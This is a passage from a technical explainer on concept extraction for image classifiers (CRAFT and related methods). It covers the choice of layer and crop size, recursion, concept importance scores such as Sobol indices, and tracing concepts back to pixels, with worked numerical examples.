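Averaging also discards the arrangement of features within the crop. This matters little at ResNet50's last convolutional layer, because the network itself averages over positions in the next step. It matters more at an earlier layer, since the rest of the network still uses the arrangement. In their documentation for Xplique, a software toolbox that includes CRAFT, Fel and colleagues strongly recommend cutting the network just before its own averaging step, so that the grid of positions remains available for tracing concepts back to pixels.

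Crops need no grey filling, but they rely on the network having been trained on crops. If a network was trained only on whole images, a crop might be as unlike its training data as one of ACE's cut-out segments.

The crop size also limits what can become a concept. A crop 64 pixels wide covers about 8% of a 224-pixel image, and resizing enlarges its contents 3.5 times. A feature much wider than the crop, such as the outline of a whole animal, never appears whole. A much smaller feature always appears with its neighbours, and NMF can separate them only if they occur in different combinations across the crops. ACE cuts every photo at three scales, while CRAFT uses one.

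### Choosing the layer, the number of concepts and the crop size

The analyst chooses all three settings, and the usual values vary. Fel and colleagues extracted 25 concepts per class in all their experiments. The example in their software package uses 10 concepts and 64-pixel crops, and the package's instructions suggest at least 500 images of the class, because NMF can't build a useful dictionary from very little data. Xplique defaults to 20 concepts and 64-pixel crops.

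The number of concepts matters more for NMF than for PCA. Adding an eleventh direction in PCA leaves the first ten unchanged, but NMF recalculates its whole dictionary of concepts when the number changes, so every concept may be different.

Bhusal and colleagues tested between 5 and 50 concepts on the networks ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2, using photos of objects, everyday scenes and faces. They measured how much accuracy fell as they removed the most important concepts, and how quickly it recovered as they restored them. Both scores improved sharply up to about 25 concepts and then levelled off.

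Unlike CRAFT's factorisation, FACE's adds a penalty for any change in the model's predictions when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones, which could affect this result. But for ImageNet the penalty had a weight of only 10⁻⁵ in this test. Bhusal and colleagues credit this weight with better scores, yet a table in their paper lists the same average change in predictions for 10⁻⁵ as for 10⁻²⁵. The penalty probably did very little at this setting, so the levelling-off near 25 may well apply to plain NMF too.

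A dictionary of 25 concepts may still be too large for people. In *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues instead choose the number by visual coherence. Their method, ABC, tries several values and keeps the one for which the top 50 crops of each concept have the most similar activations. It then drops incoherent concepts and merges near-duplicates. For the class "volcano", it merged two concepts that both showed clouds and smoke. ABC was left with 4 to 12 concepts per class. It had searched only between 7 and 20, so it could not have chosen 25, but the gap suggests that the number that best preserves predictions is larger than the number people can easily tell apart.

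Bianchi and colleagues also criticise CRAFT for using square crops of a fixed size, placed without regard to what the network responds to. Such crops can split a feature that the network treats as a whole or capture an irrelevant patch of background. ABC groups an image's similar feature maps, averages each group, and cuts a rectangle around the region where the average is strongest. This yields only three to eight crops per image, in varying shapes and sizes.

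To compare the two methods, Bianchi and colleagues analysed the answers of 216 people to 40 questions each, half about ABC's concepts and half about CRAFT's. Each question showed one example image and three groups of five images, and participants chose the group that represented the same concept as the example. The average score was 94.9% for ABC and 69.3% for CRAFT, where guessing would give about 33%. The crops may not be the main reason for this gap. Bianchi and colleagues note that CRAFT's ten concepts overlapped for many classes, which makes matching harder. ABC had already removed its own overlapping and incoherent concepts, and the study didn't test CRAFT with the same clean-up.

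Bhusal and colleagues found that crops wider than about 60 pixels scored better on all their measures. This is unsurprising, since a larger crop contains more of the object and so gives an activation closer to that of the whole photo. The team chose 64 pixels because larger crops show coarser concepts and can hide detail.

### Recursion: splitting a concept at an earlier layer

The choice of layer is harder to settle with a single number. The last block of ResNet50 gave the best results in the *Holistic Approach*, but late layers also tend to merge the features of a class. Training separates the classes by the final layer partly by pulling the activations of each class together. Researchers call the extreme form neural collapse. If the merging were complete, every photo of a parachute would produce the same activation, leaving nothing to decompose. Partial merging can produce a concept whose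 crops seem to have little in common.

Fel and colleagues therefore decompose such a concept again at an earlier layer, where its ingredients may still be separate. This is the "recursive" part of CRAFT's name. For concept j, CRAFT keeps the crops whose coefficients in column j of U are above the 90th percentile, which are the 10% where the concept is strongest. It runs these crops through a shorter encoder g′ that stops at the earlier layer, and factorises the new activations with NMF. The resulting vectors are sub-concepts of j.

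Fel and colleagues illustrate this with the ImageNet class "parachute". They split the class C into several concepts, including C₁ and C₂, then go back one layer and split C₂ into C₂,₁, C₂,₂ and C₂,₃. This produces a tree with the class at the root and increasingly specific groups of crops on the branches. In their view, ACE and ICE already perform one step of this recursion, because they take images that the final layer groups together as a class and decompose them at an earlier layer.

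The 10% rule is simple, but it ignores how common a concept is. If a concept appears in 40% of the crops, the rule keeps only the strongest quarter of those crops and may lose some of the concept's variety. If it appears in 2%, most of the selected crops hardly contain it. Repeating the rule also shrinks the data quickly. Poeta's 2,700 crops would leave 270 for a first round of sub-concepts and 27 for a second, unless the analyst cut more crops from the relevant images.

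The factorisation in each round of recursion is automatic, but a person has to decide which concepts are unclear and when to stop. Fel and colleagues nevertheless present recursion as a way to identify the right layer for each concept automatically. Xplique's documentation lists no function for recursion, so an analyst using Xplique has to select the crops and rerun the extraction by hand. Poeta and colleagues extracted concepts from a single layer, as did Bhusal and colleagues.

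A clearer sub-concept may also be less relevant to the prediction. If a late layer has merged two features completely, the head receives the same signal from either one. The sub-concepts then describe what produces the merged feature, but the difference between them doesn't affect the prediction.

### Do people find the sub-concepts clearer?

Fel and colleagues tested recursion with 73 unpaid volunteers, separately from their study of whether CRAFT helps people predict a model's answers. Of the volunteers, 36 were experts who worked in machine learning and had responded to an announcement at the researchers' own laboratory or company. The other 37 had no expertise in the field.

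In the first experiment, participants saw five crops from the same class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept. Everyone did 15 rounds with concepts and 15 with sub-concepts. In the second, they saw one crop and two groups containing it, a sub-concept and its parent concept, and chose the group it fitted better. They did this 15 times.

| Measure | Guessing | Experts | Laypeople |
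|---|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder, concepts | 20% | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Found the intruder, sub-concepts | 20% | 74.8% (p = 0.18) | 67.0% (p = 0.043) |
| Preferred the sub-concept | 50% | 76.1% (p < 0.001) | 75.0% (p < 0.001) |

Both groups found the intruder far more often than chance, so the crops of a typical concept have something visible in common. Their scores are well below the 99% that participants reached in a similar test of ACE, but that test used different images and participants, and ACE had already discarded its less typical segments, so the scores don't fairly rank the two methods.

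The evidence that recursion makes concepts more coherent is weaker. The experts' improvement of 4.6 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The laypeople's improvement of 6 points is only just significant at the usual threshold of p = 0.05, and would not be significant after a standard correction for testing two groups.

The preference for sub-concepts is much stronger, but it is also easier to obtain. A sub-concept is a subset of the parent's crops, chosen for their similar activations, so each crop will usually fit better with that subset than with the wider group, whichever layer produced the split. Fel and colleagues did not compare recursion with splitting the same crops again at the original layer, or with extracting more concepts in the first place, so their results don't show that the earlier layer is responsible for the preference.

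## How is a concept's influence on the prediction measured?

NMF finds concept vectors that reconstruct the activations well, without using the head h. The *Holistic Approach* gives the example of a St Bernard photo, where a "grass" concept may be important for describing the activation but contribute little to the "St Bernard" logit. A concept's influence depends on how the head's output changes when the concept's coefficient changes.

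Importance scores therefore start from the logit that the head returns for one class when it receives the rebuilt activation:

y = h(uWᵀ).

An importance score φᵢ then summarises how y depends on the coefficient uᵢ. In the code released with CRAFT, the analyst chooses which class's logit to explain. A concept can therefore be important for one class and irrelevant to another.

The earlier example had the concept vectors w₁ = (2, 0, 1) and w₂ = (0, 1, 1). If the head is linear with weights c = (1, 0, 1), the logit is the sum of the activation's first and third numbers. Crop 1 had the coefficients (2, 3) and the activation (4, 3, 5), so its logit is 4 + 5 = 9. One unit of the first concept adds w₁ · c = 3 to the logit, and one unit of the second adds w₂ · c = 1. The first concept therefore contributes 2 × 3 = 6 and the second 3 × 1 = 3, so the first contributes twice as much even though its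 coefficient is smaller.

Comparing coefficients between concepts is also risky because their scale is partly arbitrary. Doubling a concept vector and halving its coefficients leaves UWᵀ unchanged. The contributions of 6 and 3 don't depend on this scale.

The scores explain the logit computed from the rebuilt activation, which can differ from the network's actual output. In an earlier example, CRAFT approximated the activation (4, 0, 1) by (3.6, 0, 1.8). With this head, the logit is 5 for the real activation and 5.4 for the rebuilt one, and no score for the two concepts accounts for the difference.

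### Gradients and removal

The simplest score is the gradient,

φᵢ = ∂h(uWᵀ)/∂uᵢ = ∇h(uWᵀ) · wᵢ,

which is 3 for the first concept and 1 for the second. Apart from the length of wᵢ, this is the directional derivative that Kim and colleagues use in TCAV. ACE and ICE also rank their concepts by TCAV scores, the share of a class's images for which the derivative is positive. With a linear head, however, the derivative is the same for every image, so a TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Both concepts in the example get a score of 1, and TCAV can't rank them.

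The gradient also takes no account of how much of a concept an image contains. If another crop has the coefficients (1, 5), the contributions are 3 and 5, but the gradients are still 3 and 1, which puts the concepts in the wrong order. Multiplying the gradient by the coefficient corrects this:

φᵢ = uᵢ × ∂h(uWᵀ)/∂uᵢ.

This score, called gradient times input, returns 6 and 3 for crop 1.

At layers further from the output, the head is no longer linear and the gradient can change abruptly from one activation to the next. Fel and colleagues argue in the CRAFT paper that directional derivatives get noisier with distance from the output. One remedy is SmoothGrad, which adds small random noise to the coefficients and averages the resulting gradients. The *Holistic Approach* uses 30 noisy copies of the coefficients. SmoothGrad makes no difference with a linear head, because all 30 gradients are identical.

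Researchers still use gradients despite these problems. *Beyond Heatmaps* ranks concepts by the absolute size of the gradient of the predicted class's probability and shows the top three. This discards the sign, so a concept that counts against the class can be shown as one of the main reasons for predicting it. Elisha and colleagues use TCAV scores to evaluate concepts from vision transformers.

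Integrated Gradients works for concepts as it does for pixels. The baseline is an activation with no concepts at all, and all the coefficients grow together to their actual values:

φᵢ = uᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂h(αuWᵀ)/∂uᵢ dα.

Occlusion sets one coefficient to zero and records how far the logit falls:

φᵢ = h(uWᵀ) − h(u₍ᵢ₌₀₎Wᵀ).

*Drop the Details, Get the Gist* (2026) applies this idea to video recognition by removing a concept from every segment of a video and measuring the drop in the probability of the correct class. According to the paper, masking one concept at a time doesn't separate out interactions between concepts.

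The scores differ in the earlier case, where "dirt" and "ski pants" are each enough to produce "shovel". Suppose the logit is y = min(u₁ + u₂, 1) and both coefficients equal 1. Occlusion gives each concept a score of 0. The gradient is also 0, because the logit has already reached its maximum. Integrated Gradients gives each concept 0.5, because the logit rises from the baseline until both coefficients reach 0.5, and the method splits that rise equally between the two concepts.

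### Sobol indices

CRAFT varies all the coefficients at once and measures how much of the resulting variation in the logit involves each concept. The approach comes from sensitivity analysis, which researchers in physics and economics have used to find the inputs that most influence a system's output. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) had already adapted it to image regions.

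1. Draw a mask M, a list of r random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each concept.
2. Multiply each coefficient by its number in the mask. A value of 0 removes the concept, 0.5 halves it and 1 leaves it alone.
3. Rebuild the activation, pass it through the head and record the logit, Y = h((u ⊙ M)Wᵀ), where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.
4. Repeat this with many masks and compute the total Sobol index of each concept.

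The total index is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | M₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y),

where M₋ᵢ stands for all the mask values except the one for concept i. For the numerator, one holds those other values fixed, lets only Mᵢ vary, and calculates the variance of the logit. One then averages this variance over all settings of the other values. The denominator is the variance when everything varies.

For crop 1, the logit under a mask is Y = 6M₁ + 3M₂. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the total variance is 36/12 + 9/12 = 3.75. If M₂ stays fixed, a variance of 3 remains, and if M₁ stays fixed, 0.75 remains. The indices are therefore 3/3.75 = 0.8 for M₁ and 0.75/3.75 = 0.2 for M₂.

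The first concept contributes twice as much as the second, but its Sobol index is four times as large, because variance grows with the square of a contribution. This makes explanations look more concentrated on a few concepts than they are. Bhusal and colleagues rank concepts by Sobol indices and also report a Gini index of the importance scores, which is high when a few concepts dominate. Some of that dominance may come from the squaring.

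Squaring also removes the sign. Suppose the second concept counted against the class, so that Y = 6M₁ − 3M₂. The variances would be the same, and so would the indices, 0.8 and 0.2. A high Sobol index for "jeans" in the class "chain saw" therefore doesn't show whether jeans raise or lower the network's score for "chain saw". NMF doesn't prevent this, because the head can have negative weights even though the concept vectors are non-negative. To find the direction, an analyst also has to compute a signed score, such as occlusion.

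Sobol indices have an advantage when concepts interact. Suppose a logit is high only if two concepts are present together, so Y = M₁ × M₂. The total variance is 1/9 − 1/16 = 7/144. With M₂ fixed, the variance is M₂²/12, which averages 1/36, or 4/144. Each concept therefore has a total index of 4/7, and the two add up to 8/7.

The sum exceeds 1 because both indices include the interaction. Of the variance of Y, 3/7 is due to M₁ alone, 3/7 to M₂ alone and 1/7 to their interaction. A concept's total index adds up every part that involves it, so the 1/7 is counted twice. Total indices are therefore not percentages of a prediction, although they can look like percentages in a bar chart.

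In the "shovel" example, where either concept alone was enough, each has a total index of 0.6. Unlike occlusion, the Sobol method uses masks that weaken both concepts together, and under those masks each concept affects the prediction.

With 25 concepts, the variance has more than 33 million such parts, one for each possible combination. CRAFT estimates the total index without computing them separately. It uses the Jansen estimator, which compares pairs of masks that differ only in the value for concept i. Half the average squared difference between the two logits estimates the numerator of Sᵢ. Xplique uses 32 starting masks by default, so 25 concepts require a little over 800 runs of the head. These runs take little compute if the head is a single layer.

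The masks vary each concept independently. In real photos, concepts tend to occur together, such as a saw's blade and engine, so some masked activations are combinations the head rarely receives. Occlusion has a similar problem, because erasing one concept may produce an activation unlike that of any real photo.

### Testing the scores: concept deletion and insertion

Two scores can rank the same concepts differently, so researchers need a way to compare the scores. The usual tests are concept deletion and concept insertion, which they adapted from tests of pixel heatmaps.

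In concept deletion, the analyst sets the coefficients to zero one at a time, starting with the concept with the highest score, and records the output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly. Concept insertion starts with all coefficients at zero and restores them in the same order, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly.

For crop 1, deleting the first concept and then the second takes the logit from 9 to 3 to 0. The opposite order takes it from 9 to 6 to 0. If straight lines connect these points, the area under the curve is 7.5 for the first order and 10.5 for the second. A lower area is better for deletion because it means the logit falls sooner. For insertion, a higher area is better. The better order takes the logit from 0 to 6 to 9, which gives an area of 10.5, compared with 7.5 for the worse order.

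These conventions vary between papers, so it's easy to misread a table. The *Holistic Approach* reports the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Bhusal and colleagues track accuracy instead of the logit and report the area *over* the curve, where higher is better. Their method, FACE, beats CRAFT and ICE on this version of the test. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) present a network that computes its logits as sums of concept contributions, and they look for the steepest drop in both the logit and accuracy. Elisha and colleagues also use the names "concept insertion" and "concept deletion", but they generate the concept masks for each image with the segmentation model SAM.

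*Holistic Approach* also includes a third test, μFidelity. The analyst removes random sets of concepts and calculates the correlation between the drop in the output and the total importance of the removed concepts. Deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the importance scores, whereas μFidelity also depends on their sizes.

In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues used deletion and insertion tests to compare Sobol indices with TCAV scores. They extracted concepts for certain ImageNet classes from a ResNet50V2, ranked them by each score, and measured the logit as they removed or restored concepts. They ran the tests on 100,000 randomly chosen images and repeated them with five random seeds. In both tests, the logit changed more steeply when concepts were ranked by Sobol indices. The result held when they replaced NMF with PCA or two other ways of factorising the activations.

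The experiment is good evidence that Sobol indices rank concepts better than TCAV scores, but TCAV is easy to beat because it uses only the sign of each derivative, so many concepts can tie at 0 or 1. The experiment doesn't show that Sobol indices are better than gradient times input or Integrated Gradients, which also use the size of each derivative.

### Why several scores are optimal at the last layer

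The *Holistic Approach* settles part of that question with a theorem. Suppose the head is linear, with weights c and a constant b. Then the logit is

y = b + u₁(w₁ · c) + u₂(w₂ · c) + … + uᵣ(wᵣ · c).

Each concept adds a fixed contribution, uᵢ(wᵢ · c), regardless of the other concepts. Fel and colleagues prove that any score that ranks the concepts by these contributions achieves the best possible result on concept deletion and insertion.

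To see why, suppose an analyst may remove only three concepts and wants the logit to fall as far as possible. Since the contributions add up, the best choice is the three concepts with the largest contributions. With a fourth removal, the best choice is the same three plus the next largest. Ranking concepts from largest to smallest contribution is therefore best at every step, and no other ranking can produce a smaller area under the curve. The same reasoning applies to insertion. Fel and colleagues prove this formally with matroids, mathematical structures for which taking the best remaining item at each step leads to the best overall result.

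Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all equal the contributions exactly when the baseline is zero. The fourth optimal score is a concept version of RISE, which averages the logit over random masks that leave concept i at full strength. With a linear head, this average is half the contribution plus a constant shared by every concept, so it ranks the concepts in the same order as the contributions. The table shows each score for crop 1.

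| Score | First concept | Second concept | Always optimal with a linear head? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | No |
| TCAV score | 1 | 1 | No |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| Occlusion | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| RISE | 7.5 | 6 | Yes |
| Total Sobol index | 0.8 | 0.2 | No |

The same four scores are also optimal on μFidelity, with a correlation of exactly 1, because removing concepts lowers the logit by the sum of their contributions.

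Sobol indices can give a poor order for removing concepts because they don't show whether a contribution is positive or negative. Suppose three concepts contribute 6, −3 and 2 to the logit. The concept contributing −3 has the second-highest Sobol index, but removing it raises the logit. Removing the concepts in the order 6, 2, −3 lowers the logit faster. If no contribution is negative, Sobol indices give the optimal order.

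The linear case is common. In a ResNet50, only an averaging step and a linear layer follow the last convolutional block. Averaging is linear, so the theorem also covers a cut just before the averaging step, which is where Xplique's documentation recommends cutting. With this cut, the Sobol indices for an image are the squared contributions divided by their sum. An analyst can get the contributions, including their signs, from one multiplication instead of 800 runs of the head. The *Holistic Approach* proves the theorem and then uses Integrated Gradients for the rest of the paper, although CRAFT, which shares several authors with it, uses Sobol indices.

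The theorem's guarantee of optimality covers only the logit of one class. Accuracy also depends on the logits of the other classes, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the version of the test that Bhusal and colleagues use. The theorem also takes the dictionary as given. The proof would work for random concept vectors, so a perfect ranking doesn't make the concepts meaningful. A new factorisation can also produce different concepts with different scores.

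At earlier layers the argument doesn't hold, because the head contains ReLUs or other non-linear steps and the effect of removing one concept depends on which others remain. For example, "dirt" and "ski pants" might again be interchangeable and together add at most 4 to the logit for "shovel", while a third concept, "handle", adds 3. With all three fully present, the logit is 7. The best single concept to remove is "handle", which lowers the logit to 4. The best two to remove are "dirt" and "ski pants", which lowers it to 3. The best pair doesn't include the best single concept, so no ranking is best at every step.

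This is another reason to look for minimal sets of concepts, as *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* does, instead of giving each concept one score.

Fel and colleagues also compared eight importance scores at four successive blocks of a ResNet50. The scores generally did better on deletion, insertion and μFidelity at later blocks. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues likewise found that their network's built-in contributions outperformed gradients and Sobol indices most clearly at earlier layers. This is a problem for CRAFT's recursion, because the importance of a sub-concept from an earlier layer is harder to estimate than that of the original concept.

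### From single images to a whole class

The scores so far describe a single image, although Xplique can also compute Sobol indices for a set of images at once. Averaging signed scores over a class can give an influential concept an average of 0, for example if it raises the logit by 3 in half of the images and lowers it by 3 in the other half.

The *Holistic Approach* instead computes the scores φ for each image and summarises them with two numbers per concept. **Prevalence** is the number of images in which the concept has the highest score. **Reliability** is the network's accuracy on those images. A concept is prevalent but unreliable if the network often depends on it and is often wrong when it does.

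For the class "lemon", Fel and colleagues interpreted four of the concepts as the texture of the peel, the shape of a lemon wedge, a pile of round yellow objects, and green objects hanging on a tree. The peel had the highest score in 90% of the images. When the pile of yellow objects had the highest score, the network was right only 40% of the time.

An engineer could use the second figure to decide which photos to examine, but it doesn't prove that the concept causes the mistakes. Photos of piles of fruit may be harder to classify, whichever concept the network relies on. The figure also comes from at most a tenth of the images, since the peel dominated in the rest. Prevalence counts only the top concept in each image, so a concept that came a close second in every image would have a prevalence of zero.

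To show more of this variation, Fel and colleagues draw a "strategic cluster graph". Each image has a list of importance scores, one for each concept. The UMAP algorithm places the images on a two-dimensional map so that those with similar scores lie close together, and the colour of each point shows the image's most important concept. Two photos of lemons that look different can therefore be close together if the network depends on the same concepts for both.

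Fel and colleagues then used the graph to examine images the network had misclassified as lemons. One showed an orange, and they attribute the error to the texture its peel shares with a lemon's. Another showed a cathedral roof, and the most important concept was the wedge shape. As with the astronaut's ski pants, an analyst can test this explanation by setting the coefficient for the wedge to zero, running the head again, and checking whether "lemon" is still the network's top prediction.

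## How is a concept traced back to pixels?

To find which part of the cathedral roof produced the wedge-shape concept, an analyst has to trace the concept's coefficient back through the encoder g to the pixels. The concept's importance score doesn't show its location.

The result is a coloured overlay, which can answer either of two questions. A concept map shows which pixels raise the concept's coefficient uᵢ. A contribution map shows which pixels raise the logit y of a class by way of that concept. In terms of gradients, the concept map shows

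∂uᵢ/∂x,

and the contribution map shows

∂y/∂uᵢ × ∂uᵢ/∂x.

Suppose a photo of a chain saw also contains jeans, and each unit of the "jeans" concept lowers the "chain saw" logit by 2. The concept map marks the jeans. The contribution map marks the same pixels, but with every value multiplied by −2. If the concept had no effect on the logit, the contribution map would be blank. A reader who mistakes the concept map for the contribution map will wrongly conclude that the jeans helped the network recognise the saw.

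In this example, the two maps differ only by a constant factor because the photo has a single coefficient for "jeans". Some methods instead compute a coefficient at every position of the feature maps, so the factor can vary across the photo and the two maps can differ in shape.

### Crops and grids of coefficients

The simplest way to locate a concept is to look at the crops with the highest coefficients and note where in the photo they came from. In Poeta's rabbit exercise, each crop covers about a tenth of the photo, so this gives only a rough location. Because the encoder processes each crop alone and enlarged, the same patch of fur may also produce a different activation within the whole photo.

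Computing a coefficient at each position of the whole photo, as ICE does, gives a finer map. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk did this two years earlier in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018). They arranged each concept's coefficients into one small grid per photo, then enlarged the grid to the photo's size with bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between cell centres with weighted averages of the nearest cells.

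On photos of a gymnast, a single concept covered most of the body. Using two concepts separated the midsection from the limbs, and using three also separated the arms from the legs. The fourth concept marked the balance beam.

These maps are coarse. For a 224-pixel photo, the final grid of a ResNet50 has 7 by 7 positions, so each cell is 32 pixels wide. Collins and colleagues describe their maps as blobs that don't line up exactly with the objects. They compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines in five sets of photos, using one concept per set. On average, the area shared by map and outline was 51% of the area covered by at least one of them.

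They then refined the maps with a conditional random field, a model that favours giving neighbouring pixels of similar colour the same label. This raised the average overlap to 62%. The refinement helps cut objects out of photos, but the sharper edges come from the photo, so a crisp outline around an elephant doesn't show that the network's response stopped at the elephant's edge.

In ICE, Zhang and colleagues rescale each grid to run from 0 to 1 and highlight everything above 0.5. Rescaling each photo separately can hide how strong a concept is, because a grid with coefficients between 0 and 10 can look exactly like one with coefficients between 0 and 0.1. The grid method is still in use. Example code in Overcomplete, a newer library from the Kempner Institute at Harvard University, lays 14 by 14 grids for 10,000 concepts over photos 256 pixels wide.

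Enlarging a grid assumes that each cell's coefficient comes from the pixels directly beneath it. If a cell over the grass has a high coefficient partly because of the cow next to it, the map will still mark only the grass.

### Covering pixels and recomputing the coefficient

To test the pixels directly by masking, the analyst covers part of the photo, runs the result through g, solves for the coefficients with the dictionary W fixed, and records how much the concept's coefficient has fallen. If covering the astronaut's legs lowered the coefficient for "ski pants" from 0.8 to 0.2, the legs would get a score of 0.6. Fel and colleagues note in the CRAFT paper that existing masking methods, such as RISE, can produce concept maps this way, because each masked photo adds only one small optimisation problem.

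Most of the computing time goes to running the encoder, which includes nearly the whole network when it ends at a late layer. Covering a 224-pixel photo with one 16-pixel square at a time takes 196 runs, and RISE needs many more masks. Each run gives the coefficients of all concepts, so making 25 concept maps takes hardly longer than making one. Masking with grey squares has the same weakness as ACE's grey filling.

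### Differentiating a coefficient that has no formula

Back-propagation is faster because it needs only one backward pass per concept. By the chain rule,

∂uᵢ/∂x = ∂uᵢ/∂a × ∂a/∂x,

where a = g(x) is the activation. Standard software computes the second factor, which describes how the activation depends on the pixels. The first factor is harder to obtain. CRAFT finds u by minimising the error ½‖a − uWᵀ‖², not from a formula that one could differentiate.

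One tempting solution is to drop the requirement that u be non-negative. Ordinary least squares then gives an explicit formula,

u = aW(WᵀW)⁻¹,

which uses the pseudo-inverse of Wᵀ. Its derivative is simple, but it belongs to a different problem, in which an image can contain a negative amount of a concept. Fel and colleagues reject it for this reason. Another option is to back-propagate through every step of the search, but this takes more computation the longer the search runs.

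CRAFT uses implicit differentiation, which requires only an equation that the solution satisfies. For example, if y depends on x through y³ + y = x, we can find its slope without a formula for y. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives (3y² + 1) × dy/dx = 1. At x = 2, the solution is y = 1, so the slope is 1/4.

CRAFT applies the same idea to the coefficients.

1. Write down the conditions that the best u satisfies, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. They involve a second list of numbers, ū, with one "dual variable" per concept:

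   (uWᵀ − a)W = ū,  u ≥ 0,  ū ≥ 0,  and uᵢūᵢ = 0 for every concept i.

2. Move everything in the equations to one side, so that they take the form F(u, ū, a) = 0.

3. Apply the implicit function theorem. If a changes slightly, u and ū must change in such a way that F stays at zero, which gives

   ∂(u, ū)/∂a = −(∂₁F)⁻¹ ∂₂F.

   Here ∂₁F is the derivative of F with respect to u and ū together, and ∂₂F is its derivative with respect to a.

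4. For concept i, take v = ∂uᵢ/∂a from this result and treat it as a fixed list of numbers. Back-propagating the single number g(x) · v through the encoder then gives ∂uᵢ/∂x.

The left side of the first condition is the rate at which the error changes as each coefficient grows. If a concept is present, uᵢ is positive, so ūᵢ must be zero. The error is then flat, so neither more nor less of the concept would improve the fit. If a concept is absent, ūᵢ is the rate at which adding a little of it would increase the error.

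Fel and colleagues state the result for the full factorisation, in which W can also change. For a new photo W stays fixed, and the formula becomes much simpler. If W₊ contains only the vectors of the concepts that are present, with coefficients u₊, then

∂u₊/∂a = (W₊ᵀW₊)⁻¹W₊ᵀ,

and the derivative for every absent concept is zero. This is the pseudo-inverse again, but restricted to the concepts that the photo contains.

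The NMF program in the scikit-learn library doesn't return the dual variables, so Fel and colleagues wrote their own solver, which starts from scikit-learn's solution. The solver runs in a different software framework from the vision model, so they had to pass v between the two by hand. With a fixed dictionary, an analyst could avoid this solver, because the first condition gives ū directly from u.

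### A worked case

The earlier example had the concept vectors w₁ = (2, 0, 1) and w₂ = (0, 1, 1). The products of these vectors with each other form the table

WᵀW = [5 1; 1 2], with the inverse (1/9) × [2 −1; −1 5],

where a semicolon separates the rows. For the activation (4, 3, 5), both concepts are present, with coefficients 2 and 3. The gradient of the first coefficient is therefore

(2w₁ − w₂)/9 = (4, −1, 1)/9.

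For the activation a = (4, 0, 1), the constraint sets the second coefficient to 0, so only w₁ remains. Its coefficient is (w₁ · a)/(w₁ · w₁) = 9/5 = 1.8, and the gradient of that coefficient with respect to a is w₁/5 = (0.4, 0, 0.2).

| | Activation (4, 3, 5) | Activation (4, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients from the pseudo-inverse | 2 and 3 | 1.89 and −0.44 |
| Coefficients with the constraint | 2 and 3 | 1.8 and 0 |
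| Gradient of concept 1 | (4, −1, 1)/9 | (0.4, 0, 0.2) |
| Gradient of concept 2 | (−2, 5, 4)/9 | (0, 0, 0) |

In the first column, the gradient of concept 1 has a negative entry for the activation's second number, although w₁ is zero there. Raising that number increases the coefficient of concept 2. Concept 2 then also accounts for more of the third number, which leaves less of it for concept 1, so the coefficient of concept 1 falls.

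This competition also affects the pixel maps. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises only the third number, by 0.9. For the activation (4, 3, 5), the coefficient of concept 1 rises by 0.1 and that of concept 2 by 0.4. For (4, 0, 1), where concept 2 is absent, the same change raises the coefficient of concept 1 by 0.18. So the map for "ski pants" depends on which other concepts are in the dictionary and present in the photo. A negative value on the map may mean only that a pixel fits another concept better.

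An absent concept has a gradient of zero, so its map is blank whether the concept was nearly present or nowhere close. The dual variable shows how close it was. For the activation (4, 0, 1), the dual variable for concept 2 is 0.8, and concept 2 appears once the activation's second number rises above 0.8.

At that point both coefficients change continuously, but their gradients jump. The gradient of concept 1 goes from (0.4, 0, 0.2) to about (0.44, −0.11, 0.11), and that of concept 2 goes from zero to about (−0.22, 0.56, 0.44). Two almost identical photos on either side of the switch can therefore have visibly different maps. Exactly at the switch, u₂ and ū₂ are both zero, ∂₁F has no inverse, and the gradient doesn't exist.

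The *Holistic Approach* found many zeros among NMF's coefficients, which shows that absent concepts are common. The constraint therefore matters even for ordinary photos.

Masking and gradients can give different results for an absent concept. Suppose covering some pixels lowers the first number of the activation (4, 0, 1) from 4 to 1. The new activation, (1, 0, 1), has coefficients of about 0.56 and 0.22, so covering the pixels made concept 2 appear. A masking method would give those pixels a negative score for concept 2, while the gradient map would be blank.

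### From the CRAFT paper to the released code

Implicit differentiation allows any gradient-based attribution method to be applied to concepts. For the chain-saw example, Fel and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which computes a gradient-weighted sum of feature maps. If Grad-CAM is applied at the layer the concepts came from, the result is almost the same as a grid of coefficients.

CRAFT averages the activation over all positions before solving for the coefficients, so every position has the same gradient, v divided by the number of positions. Apart from that constant, Grad-CAM gives position p, with activation aₚ, the value v · aₚ, or zero if this is negative. If the same concepts are present at p as in the average, v · aₚ is exactly the coefficient that the grid method would compute at p.

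Suppose a grid has only two positions, with activations (4, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 3). Both concepts are present in the average, so v = (4, −1, 1)/9 for concept 1. Grad-CAM gives the two positions the values 1.89 and 0. Solving for the coefficients at each position gives 1.8 and 0, so the two maps would look the same after enlargement.

The gradient is more clearly useful in methods that compute it all the way back to the pixels, such as saliency or Integrated Gradients, because their maps have a value for every pixel instead of every 32-pixel cell. But these maps can also contain noise from the encoder's gradients, so a more detailed map isn't necessarily more accurate.

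The released software appears to use the enlarged grid by default. Fel and colleagues' documentation for Xplique lists implicit differentiation as one of CRAFT's three ingredients, but the function that draws concept maps has no setting for choosing an attribution method. The advice to cut the network before its averaging step is also consistent with using a grid. When Poeta ran Xplique's version of CRAFT, the notebook printed a warning from scikit-learn's NMF solver, which doesn't return the dual variables. Fel and colleagues also released a separate package with the paper, but its quick-start guide covers only fitting the concepts and estimating their importance, and leaves drawing the maps to example notebooks.

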